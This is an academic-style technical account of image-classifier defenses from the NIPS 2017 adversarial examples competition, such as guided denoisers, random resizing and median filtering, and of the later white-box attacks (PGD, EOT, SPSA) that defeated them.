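The U-net removed about 62% of the pixel error in the oblivious set, yet Inception v3 was slightly less accurate on the cleaned images than on the untreated ones. The autoencoder left more than twice as much error but produced much better accuracy. Its error on clean images was the same, 0.0360, which explains its 58.3% accuracy on them. Apparently it removed much of the attacker's pattern along with the photograph's fine detail. On the transfer set, the U-net did improve accuracy, by nearly 15 points.

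### How small errors grow

To find out why cleaner pixels did not lead to better labels, Liao and colleagues followed the leftover noise through Inception v3. With $f_l(x)$ as the output of layer $l$ and $x_p$ as a perturbed image, they computed

$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(x_p)-f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}$$

A value of 0.1 means that the layer's output has changed by a tenth of its own size. The perturbation that remained after the pixel denoiser started out much smaller than the attacker's but grew from layer to layer. At the top layer, it was close to the perturbation from untreated adversarial images and far above that from random Gaussian noise. The team called this the error amplification effect.

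The measurement covers only 30 images from one attack, which the team chose because it produced a large mismatch between pixels and labels, but their accuracy figures for single attacks support the same conclusion. FGSM's perturbation at a bound of 4 is exactly a quarter of its perturbation at 16, apart from clipping at the ends of the color scale. According to the supplement by Liao and colleagues, the undefended Inception v3 labeled 23.9% of the FGSM images correctly at a bound of 16 and 21.6% at a bound of 4. A denoiser that evenly removed three quarters of the perturbation would therefore not have improved accuracy. The pixel guided denoiser scored 21.8% on the same images at a bound of 16.

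The attacker chose the direction of the perturbation, so whatever remains after partial denoising still pushes the classifier the same way, whereas random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

Later measurements suggest that the growth is less steady than the team implied by calling it progressive. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) compared clean and altered inputs in 12 combinations of dataset and model. The change grew at some layer by more than harmless alterations would explain in about 88% of attacked inputs and about 4% of harmlessly altered ones. On average, the largest jump between two neighboring layers made up 70% of the total. Because they measured growth differently from the team, by adding up the ratios of each layer's change to the previous layer's, their result refines the team's account of amplification rather than contradicting it.

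If the damage builds up inside the network, a defender can also try to remove it there. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2019) cleaned the network's internal features instead of the image and added adversarial training. It reports that the resulting model won the defense track of CAAD 2018 with 50.6% accuracy against 48 attackers. An image counted as correct only if the model withstood every attack on it.

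### Training on the classifier's responses

TSAIL kept its U-net in front of the classifier and changed only what the U-net learned from. The new loss compares the classifier's responses to the two images at a high layer, instead of comparing the images themselves:

$$L_{\text{guided}} = \|f_l(\hat x)-f_l(x)\|_1$$

This is the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD). Each training step runs as follows:

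1. The denoiser turns an altered image $x^{adv}$ into $\hat x$.
2. The classifier processes both $\hat x$ and the clean original $x$.
3. The program computes the distance between the two responses at layer $l$.
4. It carries the gradient of this distance back through the classifier and into the denoiser, and changes only the denoiser's weights.

iwiwi trained its attack network in much the same way, with a trainable network feeding altered images to fixed classifiers, but with the opposite aim.

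The two losses can rank denoisers differently, as an invented example shows. Suppose an image has two pixels, $a$ and $b$, and the classifier's only output is $5a-0.1b$. One denoiser leaves an error of 1 in each pixel, so its pixel loss is 2 and the classifier's output is off by 4.9. Another leaves an error of 0.1 in $a$ and 5 in $b$, so its pixel loss is 5.1 but the output is off by $0.5-0.5=0$. Training on pixels favors the first denoiser, while training on the classifier's responses favors the second, even though its image is further from the original.

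The team tried three kinds of guidance:

- **Features.** The loss compares the outputs of the last convolutional layer. In Inception v3 these are 131,072 numbers per image, so the denoiser gets detailed guidance.
- **Logits.** The loss compares the raw class scores, of which there are about a thousand. They contain less detail but bear directly on the label.
- **Class labels.** The program drops the comparison and uses the classifier's ordinary loss for the true label.

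Only the version guided by class labels needs to know what a picture shows. The others need only pairs of clean and altered images.

For training, the team took 30,000 ImageNet images, 30 from each class, and ran seven attacks on each, which gave 210,000 adversarial images. Four of the attacks used FGSM, one each against Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 and a ResNet, and one against all three together. The other three used I-FGSM against the three models together, with two, four and eight steps. The team drew the perturbation bound for each image at random from the integers 1 to 16. They used another 10,000 images, altered in the same way, to pick the best version of the denoiser.

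### Accuracy on the two test sets

The comparison includes an Inception v3 with ensemble adversarial training, a smaller relative of the organizers' baseline. Accuracy in percent:

| Defense | Clean | Oblivious, bound 4 | Oblivious, bound 16 | Transfer, bound 4 | Transfer, bound 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 61.2 | 41.0 |
| Pixel guided denoiser | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
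| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9 | 69.8 | 58.0 | 72.4 | 62.0 |
| HGD, features | 76.1 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 71.8 |
| HGD, logits | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 72.2 |
| HGD, class labels | 74.9 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 71.1 |

Changing the loss raised accuracy on the oblivious set at a bound of 16 from 13.8% to 69.2%, with the same network design and training images. The perturbation at Inception v3's last layer fell to about the level that random noise produced. The logit version lost half a percentage point on clean images, and on the transfer set at a bound of 16 it scored only four points below its clean accuracy. The team used this version in most later experiments.

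Oddly, the version guided by class labels did better on the oblivious set at a bound of 4 than on clean images. Label leaking may explain this. When an attacker computes FGSM from the true label, the perturbation contains traces of that label, and a network trained on such images can learn to use them. Liao and colleagues mention the effect as a known weakness of FGSM but do not connect it with this result, so the explanation is a guess.

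The denoiser also took little computation to train. It needed at most 30 passes through 210,000 images, or about 6.3 million in all. The adversarially trained model took about 200 passes through ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images, or some 250 million in all. (The paper gives both image counts ten times too low here, as 21,000 and 120,000.) The denoiser needed less training partly because the method starts with a classifier that someone else had already trained.

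On the oblivious set, the comparison with adversarial training is uneven because the examples targeted an ordinary Inception v3 rather than the adversarially trained version. The team therefore rebuilt the set to target the adversarially trained model, but that model's accuracy at a bound of 16 rose from 58.0% to 61.7%. Examples made from its own gradients were weaker than those made from an ordinary model's, a sign of gradient masking that Tramèr and colleagues had found in an older model. With a logit-guided denoiser in front of it, the adversarially trained model scored 72.5%, so the denoiser still had an advantage in the fairer test.

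A harder transfer test gave a more mixed result. Liao and colleagues built examples on five models together, including Inception v4, VGG-16 and the organizers' baseline, and used either FGSM or I-FGSM with eight steps. Accuracy in percent:

| Defense | FGSM, bound 4 | FGSM, bound 16 | I-FGSM, bound 4 | I-FGSM, bound 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 22.8 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 66.7 | 50.2 | 67.6 | 59.3 |
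| HGD, logits | 72.8 | 70.5 | 69.2 | 59.4 |

The team claims a large margin over adversarial training here too, which is true against FGSM, but the two defenses are practically tied against I-FGSM at a bound of 16. The tie probably overstates the denoiser's relative strength, because one of the source models had been through ensemble adversarial training and so resembled the adversarially trained defense. If each defense is scored on whichever of the two attacks hurt it more at that bound, the denoiser is still ahead, 59.4% to 50.2%. But the leading contestants used iterative attacks on several models, and the denoiser had no advantage against that kind of attack.

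### Other classifiers and unfamiliar classes

Liao and colleagues tested whether a denoiser trained with one classifier could protect another by putting the denoiser trained with Inception v3 in front of a ResNet. It protected the ResNet nearly as well as a denoiser trained with the ResNet itself. At a bound of 16, it raised the ResNet's accuracy from 38.4% to 71.7% on the oblivious set and from 48.6% to 72.7% on the transfer set, while the denoiser trained with the ResNet reached 72.9% and 74.6%. The Inception v3 denoiser lowered the ResNet's accuracy on clean images by about one point.

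The ResNet experiment shows that the denoiser's corrections do not depend on peculiarities of Inception v3. It does not test them on a classifier unrelated to the training attacks, because those attacks had used a ResNet as a source model.

The team also trained a denoiser on images from 750 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and tested it on the other 250. At a bound of 16, it scored 65.7% on the oblivious set and 72.2% on the transfer set, compared with 69.2% and 72.2% for the denoiser trained on every class. The 250 classes were not wholly absent from training, because the guiding classifier had been trained on all 1,000 and its logits include a score for each. Still, the denoiser lost little accuracy without images of those classes, so it must have learned mainly about adversarial perturbations rather than the appearance of particular objects.

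### More pixel noise, not less

The logit-guided denoiser's output was further from the original photograph than the adversarial image was. In pixel terms, the denoiser added noise.

Liao and colleagues plotted the change each denoiser predicted at each pixel against the change the attacker had made, and fitted a straight line. A perfect denoiser would give a slope of 1 with no scatter. The pixel-guided denoiser's slope was below 1, so it removed only part of the perturbation. The logit-guided denoiser's slope was above 1, so it tended to overshoot, and its predictions were widely scattered.

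The pixel guided denoiser therefore failed partly because it corrected too little. To test how much of the failure this explained, the team doubled every correction, which brought the slope close to 1. Accuracy on the oblivious set at a bound of 16 rose from 13.8% to 50.8%, and on the transfer set from 55.7% to 67.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 75.3% to 73.7%. Stronger correction closed about two thirds of the gap to the logit-guided denoiser on the oblivious set. The rest must come from where and how the logit-guided denoiser makes its changes.

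The name "denoiser" is thus slightly misleading. The network produces a counter-perturbation, a pattern that pushes the classifier's response back toward its response to the clean image. Pixel changes that don't affect the classifier's response don't affect the network's loss either, as in the two-pixel example. The counter-perturbation also works on other classifiers, as adversarial perturbations often do.

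Many later defenses that clean an image before classifying it assume instead that the classifier should work because the cleaned image looks like its ordinary training data. *NADD* (2026), which proposes one such defense, describes a line of work that runs from denoisers in front of classifiers to generative models that do the same job. HGD's output only has to produce the right response from the classifier, even if it looks nothing like the classifier's training data, and HGD was trained to do this for the kinds of perturbation in its own training set.

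### The system TSAIL submitted

TSAIL's contest entry used four pretrained classifiers: an Inception v3 and an Inception ResNet v2, both with ensemble adversarial training, and two ordinary networks, ResNet-152 and ResNeXt-101. Each had its own denoiser in front of it. The program ran each image through all four denoisers, passed each result to the matching classifier, averaged the four sets of logits and chose the class with the highest score.

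Tests on smaller combinations support giving every classifier its own denoiser. Liao and colleagues combined an ordinary and an adversarially trained Inception v3, each behind its own logit-guided denoiser, and measured 73.4% accuracy on the oblivious set at a bound of 16 and 75.7% on the transfer set. When they gave both classifiers the average of the two denoised images, accuracy fell to 67.6% and 74.5%. Averaging may weaken both counter-perturbations, each of which works best for a particular classifier. Averaging the two classifiers without denoisers gave 30.0% and 56.6%.

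The submission used feature-guided denoisers, although the logit-guided version had done slightly better in the main experiments. The team doesn't explain the choice, which probably mattered little because the differences were at most two points.

The training data for the entry differed from that of the experiments. The team ran 14 procedures on 15,000 images, which again gave 210,000 training images, and on another 5,000 for validation. All of them used a bound of 16:

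- Two were not attacks. One left the image clean, and the other moved each pixel up or down by 16 at random.
- Three were FGSM attacks on different sets of one to three models.
- Five were I-FGSM attacks with two, four or eight steps on seven or eight models together.
- One was a four-step attack on eight models whose steps shrank from 40% of the bound to 10%.
- Three were adaptive in their effort. They began with a quick attack and moved on to stronger ones, ending with 20 steps of I-FGSM, until the image fooled all eight models.

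Clean images and random noise presumably kept the denoisers from treating every image, or every grainy one, as adversarial. Training only at a bound of 16 was risky because most contest batches had smaller bounds, but the entry's average score of 95.3% suggests that it did no serious harm.

### How familiar the contest's attacks were

The training attacks closely resembled those in the final. According to Kurakin and colleagues, TSAIL's own winning attack used the same eight models as its sources. Five of them were also among the seven source models in Sangxia's attack. Most other leading attacks also took repeated gradient steps on several public models, the kind of attack that TSAIL had trained its denoisers to undo.

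This was not improper, and entering the attack tracks gave the team a good idea of what to expect. But the high average reflects performance against familiar attacks. Sangxia's attack was less familiar because, although its source models overlapped with those used in training, it randomly distorted the image before computing each gradient, which none of the 14 procedures did. It fooled every counted defense on at least 34.1% of the images.

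Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the denoiser's ability depends on how representative its training attacks are. They suggest adding images from adversarial transformation networks, the kind of attack that iwiwi entered, to the training set. Kurakin and colleagues do not name the attack that reduced the defense to 11.8%, so it is unclear whether a missing type of training attack was the cause.

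### Tests that left out the denoiser

The paper calls the oblivious set the "white-box" test set and claims greater robustness to white-box attacks in its abstract. It acknowledges in a footnote that these attacks "should be called oblivious attacks". The 69.2% therefore measures resistance to an attacker who has all of Inception v3's weights but does not know about the denoiser.

An attacker who knew about the denoiser could treat it and the classifier as a single, deeper network. Every operation in the U-net has a usable derivative, and the denoiser makes no random choices. Training already carries gradients back through the classifier into the denoiser, and an attacker only has to carry them one stage further, to the input image. TSAIL published the entry's code, *Guided-Denoise*, with trained weights, so outsiders did not have to rebuild anything. Athalye and Carlini (2018) report in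 *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* that ordinary PGD through both networks reduced accuracy to 0%.

Liao and colleagues had argued that attackers of real systems seldom have such access, so resistance to transfer attacks is more useful. All their experiments fit that view, but even their transfer tests used source models without a denoiser. An attacker without TSAIL's weights could have trained a similar denoiser, put it in front of a public classifier and attacked the pair. They did not test this kind of attack.

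## Random resizing, median filtering and other high-ranked defenses

TSAIL trained its denoisers on 210,000 images, but the teams in second and fourth place did no training. They applied a simple image operation to each input before passing it to publicly available classifiers.

### iyswim's random resizing and padding

The runner-up, iyswim, was a team of five: Cihang Xie, Zhishuai Zhang and Alan Yuille of Johns Hopkins University, Jianyu Wang of Baidu Research, and Zhou Ren of Snap. Like TSAIL, they started from the idea that iterative attacks overfit to the source model. If a perturbation depends on exactly how the pixels enter one network, a small change in the image's size or position might stop it from working. If the change is random, even an attacker who has the classifier's weights cannot know which version of the image the classifier will see.

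The program does the following with each image of 299 by 299 pixels:

1. It picks a whole number $r$ from 310 to 330 at random and enlarges the image to $r$ by $r$ pixels.
2. It places the result at a random position in a square of 331 by 331 pixels and fills the border with zeros.
3. It flips the image with a probability of one half.
4. It classifies the result with the ensemble adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, the organizers' baseline.

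It repeats this 30 times with new random choices and averages the predictions. Xie, Zhang and colleagues, in *NIPS2017 adv challenge defense*, the notes to their code, give the number of possible positions for an image of width $r$ as

$$(331-r+1)^2$$

An image resized to 310 pixels leaves 21 spare columns to divide between left and right. The left side can get 0 to 21 of them, so the image has 22 possible horizontal positions. It also has 22 vertical positions, for a total of 484. At 330 pixels it has only four. Over all 21 sizes there are 3,794 combinations of size and position, or 7,588 with flipping.

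The original design allowed sizes from 299 up, which gives 12,528 patterns without flipping. The team narrowed the range for the contest to raise accuracy, which removed more than two thirds of the patterns.

The entry scored 92.4% and the same classifier without these additions scored 77.3%, so the entry's error rate was about a third of the baseline's. Randomness may not account for all of the improvement, because the baseline made a single prediction per image and iyswim averaged 30. The repeated predictions also explain why the entry took 126 seconds for a typical batch and the baseline only 17.

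In slides also titled *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Wang and colleagues argue that their entry in effect faced white-box attacks, because nearly all the top attack teams used the same public classifier as a source model. But those teams didn't know about the resizing, which makes them oblivious attackers, like the ones in TSAIL's "white-box" tests. The score therefore measures how well the defense resists someone who has the classifier but not the whole defense.

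### The team's tests with informed attackers

iyswim did go further than TSAIL and test its defense against attackers who knew about it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, the full paper on the method, used 5,000 ImageNet validation images that four networks all labeled correctly. The defense used the wider range of sizes, from 299 to 330, and made one random draw per image rather than 30. The team ran it three times and averaged the accuracy. On clean images, randomization cost between 0.7 and 2.7 percentage points, depending on the network.

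The three attacks were FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The last two search for the smallest perturbation, measured by its L2 norm, that changes the label. DeepFool treats the boundaries between classes as flat near the current image, steps across the nearest one, and repeats this until the label changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimizes the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that applies until the classifier outputs a wrong label.

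Xie and colleagues gave the attacker three levels of knowledge:

- The oblivious attacker computes gradients on the bare classifier.
- The single-pattern attacker knows the defense and its range of sizes, and attacks the classifier with one fixed pattern in front of it, the original image in the center with 16 zeros on every side.
- The ensemble-pattern attacker tries to fool 21 patterns at once, made from five sizes and up to five positions for each. This took so much computation that the team used only 500 images.

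The table gives the accuracy of the randomized defense, in percent:

| Classifier and attack | Oblivious | One pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, FGSM at a bound of 10 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 32.8 |
| Inception v3, DeepFool | 98.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 |
| Inception v3, Carlini-Wagner | 96.9 | 97.4 | 62.9 |
| Ensemble adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, FGSM at a bound of 10 | 94.3 | 95.2 | 87.9 |
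| Ensemble adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, DeepFool | 99.1 | 99.2 | 93.5 |
| Ensemble adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, Carlini-Wagner | 98.8 | 99.1 | 86.1 |

Knowing about the randomization did not help an attacker who prepared for only one pattern. Preparing for 21 patterns helped a lot, even though the defense could choose from 12,528. One of the 21, with the image at the full 331 pixels, never occurs in the defense.

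Xie and colleagues call the ensemble-pattern attack very strong and take the remaining accuracy as evidence that the method works. They considered it computationally impossible to attack every pattern. But an attacker only needs to fool the model on enough patterns to succeed on a typical random draw. The attacker can try different random patterns at each step and follow the average gradient, much as Sangxia's entry did with tilted and shifted images. This approach is called expectation over transformation (EOT), and other researchers soon used it to break the defense.

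Under the FGSM attack, Inception v3's accuracy was 30.4% on the 21 patterns the attacker had prepared for and 32.8% on random ones, so the defense's random choice added only 2.4 points. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, accuracy was 0.6% on the prepared patterns and 62.9% on random ones, so that attack had overfit to its 21 patterns and had a lot of room to improve with more of them.

The high accuracies in the bottom half of the table also come from attacks that tested the contest entry poorly. Without randomization, the ensemble adversarially trained model labeled 84.4% of the FGSM images correctly at a bound of 2 and 90.2% at a bound of 10. A larger bound lets the attack change the image more, so accuracy should have fallen if FGSM were finding the model's weaknesses. Gradient masking, which Tramèr and colleagues had reduced but not eliminated in this type of model, is a likely reason it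 rose instead.

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack fool the undefended classifiers nearly every time, but their images only just cross the decision boundary, so they are easy to push back. In the paper's appendix, a small random change in brightness, which leaves every pixel in its place, raised Inception v3's accuracy from 0% to 79.4% on DeepFool images and from 0% to 34.5% on Carlini-Wagner images.

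The paper did not test attacks like the leading ones in the contest, which took many steps and used as much of the allowed perturbation as they could. Oblivious attackers fooled the randomized ensemble adversarially trained model on at most 5.7% of the images in the paper's tests, but TSAIL's momentum attack, which was also oblivious, fooled iyswim's entry on 43.2% in the contest.

### How much a one-pixel change does

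Xie and colleagues also separated resizing from padding by reducing each to one pixel. For padding, they started from images of 330 by 330 pixels, which fit into a square of 331 in four positions. The attacker prepared for three positions and the defense used the fourth. For resizing, the attacker worked at 330 pixels and the defense enlarged the result to 331. Both tests used the same 500 images. With Inception v3 as the classifier, accuracy in percent was:

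| Attack | Padding: prepared positions | Padding: fourth position | Resizing: 330 pixels | Resizing: 331 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, bound of 10 | 34.5 | 38.8 | 36.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepFool | 0.9 | 97.2 | 2.6 | 99.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.8 | 70.2 | 2.6 | 97.8 |

Making the images one pixel wider caused nearly all the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks to fail. Against these attacks, this fixed change, which the attacker had left out, worked about as well as the defense's thousands of patterns, so the defense did not depend mainly on having so many. Padding appears less effective in its test, but the attacker there had prepared for three positions rather than one, so the table does not fairly compare padding with resizing.

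FGSM perturbations remained effective after these changes much more often than those from iterative attacks. Xie and colleagues attribute this to one-step attacks overfitting less, which is consistent with the transfer results that led TSAIL to use momentum.

The team also tried random noise, filtering and JPEG compression, but according to the slides, these added little once resizing and padding were in place. The paper's appendix covers random changes to brightness, saturation, hue and contrast, which were all much less effective alone and gave only slight gains in combination. Resizing probably worked better because it changes how the attacker's pattern aligns with the pixel grid, while the color changes leave that alignment intact.

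### erko's median filter

Fourth place went to erko, whose only member was Yerkebulan Berdibekov, an independent scholar. In the report by Kurakin and colleagues, he calls his defense a very simple solution. It applies a median filter to the image, passes the result to an ensemble of adversarially trained models, and averages their predictions.

A median filter replaces each color value with the middle value in a small window around it. Berdibekov's window was two pixels by two. If the red values in a window are 118, 120, 121 and 200, the median is 120.5, whereas the mean is about 140. The filter therefore removes isolated specks and keeps edges sharp, which is why photographers use it.

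Attackers in the contest could change each pixel value by at most 16 and usually changed nearly all of them, so the perturbations were not isolated specks. If an attacker raises all four values in a window by 16, the median also rises by 16. There was therefore no obvious reason to expect the median filter to help much.

Berdibekov tested it with a modified Carlini-Wagner attack at a bound of 16, on images from the contest's development set. Attack A used seven ordinary networks as source models. Attack C used five ordinary networks and all four public adversarially trained ones. Inception v4 was in neither. These are the error rates in percent, without and with the filter in front of the classifier:

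| Classifier | A, no filter | A, filter | C, no filter | C, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 (held out) | 80.6 | 75.6 | 62.5 | 57.5 |
| Inception v3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 99.4 | 95.6 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained in 2016 | 41.3 | 43.1 | 100.0 | 40.0 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarially trained | 23.8 | 30.6 | 95.0 | 39.4 |
| All four adversarially trained models | 28.8 | 35.0 | 99.4 | 43.1 |

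The filter reduced attack C's success against the four adversarially trained models from 99.4% to 43.1%, but it reduced Inception v4's error rate only from 62.5% to 57.5%. Every percentage in the tables is a multiple of 1/160, which suggests that Berdibekov used 160 images, so the improvement for Inception v4 is eight images. Removing the perturbation should have helped Inception v4 more, since it received the same filtered images, so Berdibekov speculates that median filtering does not clean adversarial examples.

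The results for attack A support him. Attack A used none of the adversarially trained models, so it could not overfit to them, and the filter made all of them slightly worse against it. The filter helped only when the attacker had computed gradients on the same adversarially trained models. It then reduced attack C's success rate to not far above attack A's, which removed most of the advantage that having the models' weights gave over a transfer attack.

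It is less clear why this works for adversarially trained models but not for Inception v3, which the attacks also used as a source. Perhaps a perturbation must be finely adjusted to fool an adversarially trained model within the bound, so slight smoothing disrupts it, while an ordinary network is so easy to fool that even a blurred perturbation works.

The effect was even greater at a bound of 2, where the four adversarially trained models misclassified 91.9% of the images without the filter and 10.6% with it.

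With the filter in place, Berdibekov's tables show a lower error rate for the ensemble adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 alone than for all four adversarially trained models together under every attack he tried. This contradicts his statement that using all four together gave the best results. The differences are small, between two and 14 images if he tested on 160.

He also notes that these were not exactly white-box tests, because he generated the adversarial examples on models without the filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could include it when generating the examples. Each output value of a median filter is one of the input values, or the mean of two, so a gradient can pass back through the filter. A perturbation built this way would work after smoothing.

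Contestants who didn't know about Berdibekov's entry found a cruder way to achieve the same result. He reports that some attacks developed during the contest used smoothed perturbations, which fooled defenses like his on as many as 50% to 60% of the images. For example, toshi-k's attack smoothed each gradient over neighboring pixels. In the final, the most successful attack against erko fooled it on about 71% of the images.

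### Third and fifth place, and Rafael Moraes

Anil Thomas, who placed third, also relied on transformations. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* lists JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming among them. JPEG compression encodes the image in small blocks and rounds off fine detail. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so it also stops an attacker from simply passing gradients through the defense.

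TSAIL's attack fooled Thomas's defense about as often as it fooled iyswim's, and the two defenses' final scores were less than a point apart, so apparently no particular transformation was essential. But Sangxia's attack had averaged over changes like Thomas's rotation, shifting and zooming, so it was probably better suited to that defense than most attacks were.

Kurakin and colleagues give scores for Stanford & Suns, who placed fifth, and for Rafael Moraes, whose defense had the best worst-case score, but they do not describe either defense. The Stanford & Suns defense took 129 seconds to process a typical batch, the longest of the top five, which suggests that it used several classifiers or repeated predictions.

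### What the leading entries had in common

According to Sharma and colleagues, many teams worked on the input rather than the classifier because adversarial training, the one defense with a good record, was too expensive for most contestants to use on a new ImageNet model, and attackers already had the released models. Many entries therefore combined several preprocessors with several classifiers. Sharma and colleagues were surprised that the best defense of this kind, iyswim's, used only one of each.

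TSAIL, iyswim and erko all used public models with adversarial training. iyswim used one, erko used four, and TSAIL combined two with two ordinary networks. All three changed the image before classifying it, in ways the attackers did not know. They also averaged several predictions, iyswim over random draws and the other two over classifiers.

Tramèr and colleagues give much of the credit to ensemble adversarial training. They say defenses that used it did better against the worst attack than the winning defense, which scored 11.8% in the worst case. The contrast doesn't hold up well, because the winning defense also contained two of their models. Their own model, entered as the baseline with no preprocessing, scored 1.9% in the worst case.

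Changing the input probably mattered more, because so many attackers had the same weights that an attack on the public models was otherwise close to a white-box attack. Berdibekov's figures show that the change reduced it to something like a transfer attack, against which adversarial training worked reasonably well.

Averaging over random draws makes a defense's output more consistent, which can help or hurt. Suppose a perturbation has an independent 30% chance of fooling each of iyswim's random draws. A majority vote over 30 draws, which approximates averaging, would then be wrong less than 1% of the time. If the chance were 70%, the vote would be wrong about 98% of the time. Averaging thus stopped many attacks that fooled only a minority of draws, which suited a contest with many weak attacks, but it also made the defense fail more consistently against perturbations that fooled most draws.

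Moraes's defense probably did without averaging, since a program as fast as the baseline has little time for many draws or several large classifiers.

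## White-box attacks on the top defenses

In three papers from 2018, attacks with full knowledge of the methods behind the two highest-ranked defenses reduced those methods' accuracy to 1% or less. The earliest paper was public by February 3, less than three months after the contest's final leaderboard. None of the papers reports an attack on a complete contest entry, so the results apply directly to the teams' methods and only by inference to their submissions.

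### PGD through the denoiser

TSAIL's denoiser predicts the attacker's noise and subtracts it before the classifier sees the image. With $D$ as the denoiser and $f$ as the classifier, the defended system computes

$$h(x)=f\big(x-D(x)\big)$$

An oblivious attacker follows the gradient of $f$ alone. Someone who knows about the denoiser can follow the gradient of $h$, which the chain rule gives as

$$\nabla_x J(h(x),y)=\Big(I-\frac{\partial D}{\partial x}\Big)^{\top}\nabla_{\hat x}J(f(\hat x),y)\qquad\text{where } \hat x=x-D(x)$$

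The matrix $\partial D/\partial x$ gives how much each predicted noise value changes when each color value changes, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The oblivious attacker leaves out the factor in brackets and computes the classifier's gradient at $x$ instead of $\hat x$. Standard machine learning software computes the full expression automatically.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the score for a wrong label rises by 5 for each unit added to the first pixel and by 1 for each unit added to the second. The label changes once the score has risen by 10. If each pixel can change by at most 4, an oblivious attacker adds 4 to both, which would raise the score by 24 without a defense. But if the denoiser estimates the noise in each pixel as the average of the two changes, it predicts 4 for both and removes the perturbation completely.

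An attacker who computes the gradient through the denoiser finds that the score now rises by 2 for each unit added to the first pixel and falls by 2 for each unit added to the second. The attacker therefore adds 4 to the first pixel and subtracts 4 from the second. The average change is zero, so the denoiser removes nothing, and the score rises by 16.

A real denoiser is not linear, so the attack needs many small steps, each with a new gradient computed through both networks. This is ordinary PGD, and Athalye and Carlini applied it to TSAIL's released code without modification. Accuracy on ImageNet images fell to 0% at a bound of 4, though they do not give the number of images. In TSAIL's own tests, the oblivious attacks at the same bound had left the logit-guided denoiser with 75.2% accuracy.

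Athalye and Carlini also ran a targeted version with randomly chosen labels, and it succeeded every time. This is stronger evidence than the 0% result, because some ImageNet classes, such as two breeds of dog, are so similar that an attacker gains little by turning one into the other. The best targeted attack in the contest scored 40.2% with bounds of up to 16. Athalye and Carlini used the defended system's own gradient and needed a bound of only 4.

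Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) had already broken the denoiser in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, attacking their own replication of it at DeepMind. They used 1,000 random ImageNet images and a bound of only 2. The defended model labeled 75% of the images correctly when the attack ignored the denoiser, and 0% when PGD included it.

Uesato and colleagues point to a precedent for this failure in a 2014 study by Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio, who put a denoising autoencoder in front of a classifier of handwritten digits. The autoencoder stopped an attacker who didn't know about it, but the combined network was even more vulnerable to white-box attacks than the classifier alone. Liao and colleagues cite the same study as the first to propose denoising autoencoders as a defense.

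### Fresh draws against random resizing

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked the runner-up's random resizing and padding with expectation over transformation (EOT). Instead of raising the loss for one version of the image, the attacker raises the average loss over all the versions that the defense might produce. If $t$ is a random choice of size and position, drawn from the defense's own distribution $T$, the gradient of that average is

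$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[J(f(t(x)),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x J(f(t(x)),y)\big]$$

The identity holds for this defense because there are finitely many patterns, so the average is a weighted sum, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Gradients also pass back through the defense easily, since padding only moves the image and resizing computes each new color value from nearby original values.

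Computing the exact average would take thousands of gradients per step, so the attacker estimates it from a few draws:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x J(f(t_i(x)),y)$$

The attack is PGD, except that the attacker draws new patterns $t_1,\dots,t_k$ at every step. Athalye and colleagues don't say how many patterns they drew for this defense, but they found that ten draws per step gave useful gradients against another randomized defense.

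Xie and colleagues thought that an attack on every pattern might never converge, so they used the same 21 patterns throughout their strongest test. Such an attack can raise its average over those 21 patterns by exploiting peculiarities that the other patterns do not share, and this problem grows with more steps. If the attacker draws new patterns at each step, later draws soon undo a change that helps on only a few of them. Each estimate is noisy but correct on average, so the changes that remain usually work on most patterns.

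Suppose a change to the image raises the loss by 1 on each of the 21 prepared patterns and lowers it by 0.1 on all the others. The attack with fixed patterns will always make that change. If all 12,528 patterns are equally likely, a fresh draw is one of the prepared 21 only about once in 600 times, so the gradient estimated from a fresh draw will nearly always favor the opposite change.

Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on an ordinary Inception v3 defended by the random resizing and padding, using 1,000 random ImageNet images and a perturbation bound of about 8. Accuracy was 0.0%, even though they counted an image as fooled only if the defense mislabeled it ten times out of ten.

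They compare this with the 32.8% accuracy that Xie and colleagues measured under their 21-pattern attack, and say that the earlier attack overfit to its patterns. Overfitting doesn't quite explain that figure, which comes from FGSM at a bound of 10. FGSM had hardly overfit to the patterns and was weak mainly because it took only one step. So some of EOT's advantage must come from taking many steps rather than from new draws.

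Uesato and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in a replication. On 1,000 random images at a bound of 2, the 21-pattern attack reduced accuracy to 36%. When they instead drew a new pattern for each step and followed its gradient, accuracy fell to about 1%. One draw per step is enough if the steps are small, because the attack then averages over patterns as it proceeds.

### SPSA and defenses without a usable gradient

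EOT needs a gradient for each random draw, and some operations, such as the JPEG compression in Anil Thomas's third-place entry, don't provide a useful one. For such cases, Uesato and colleagues used SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), a method from 1992 that estimates a gradient from output values alone.

Their attack lowers the margin, which is the true label's logit minus the highest other logit:

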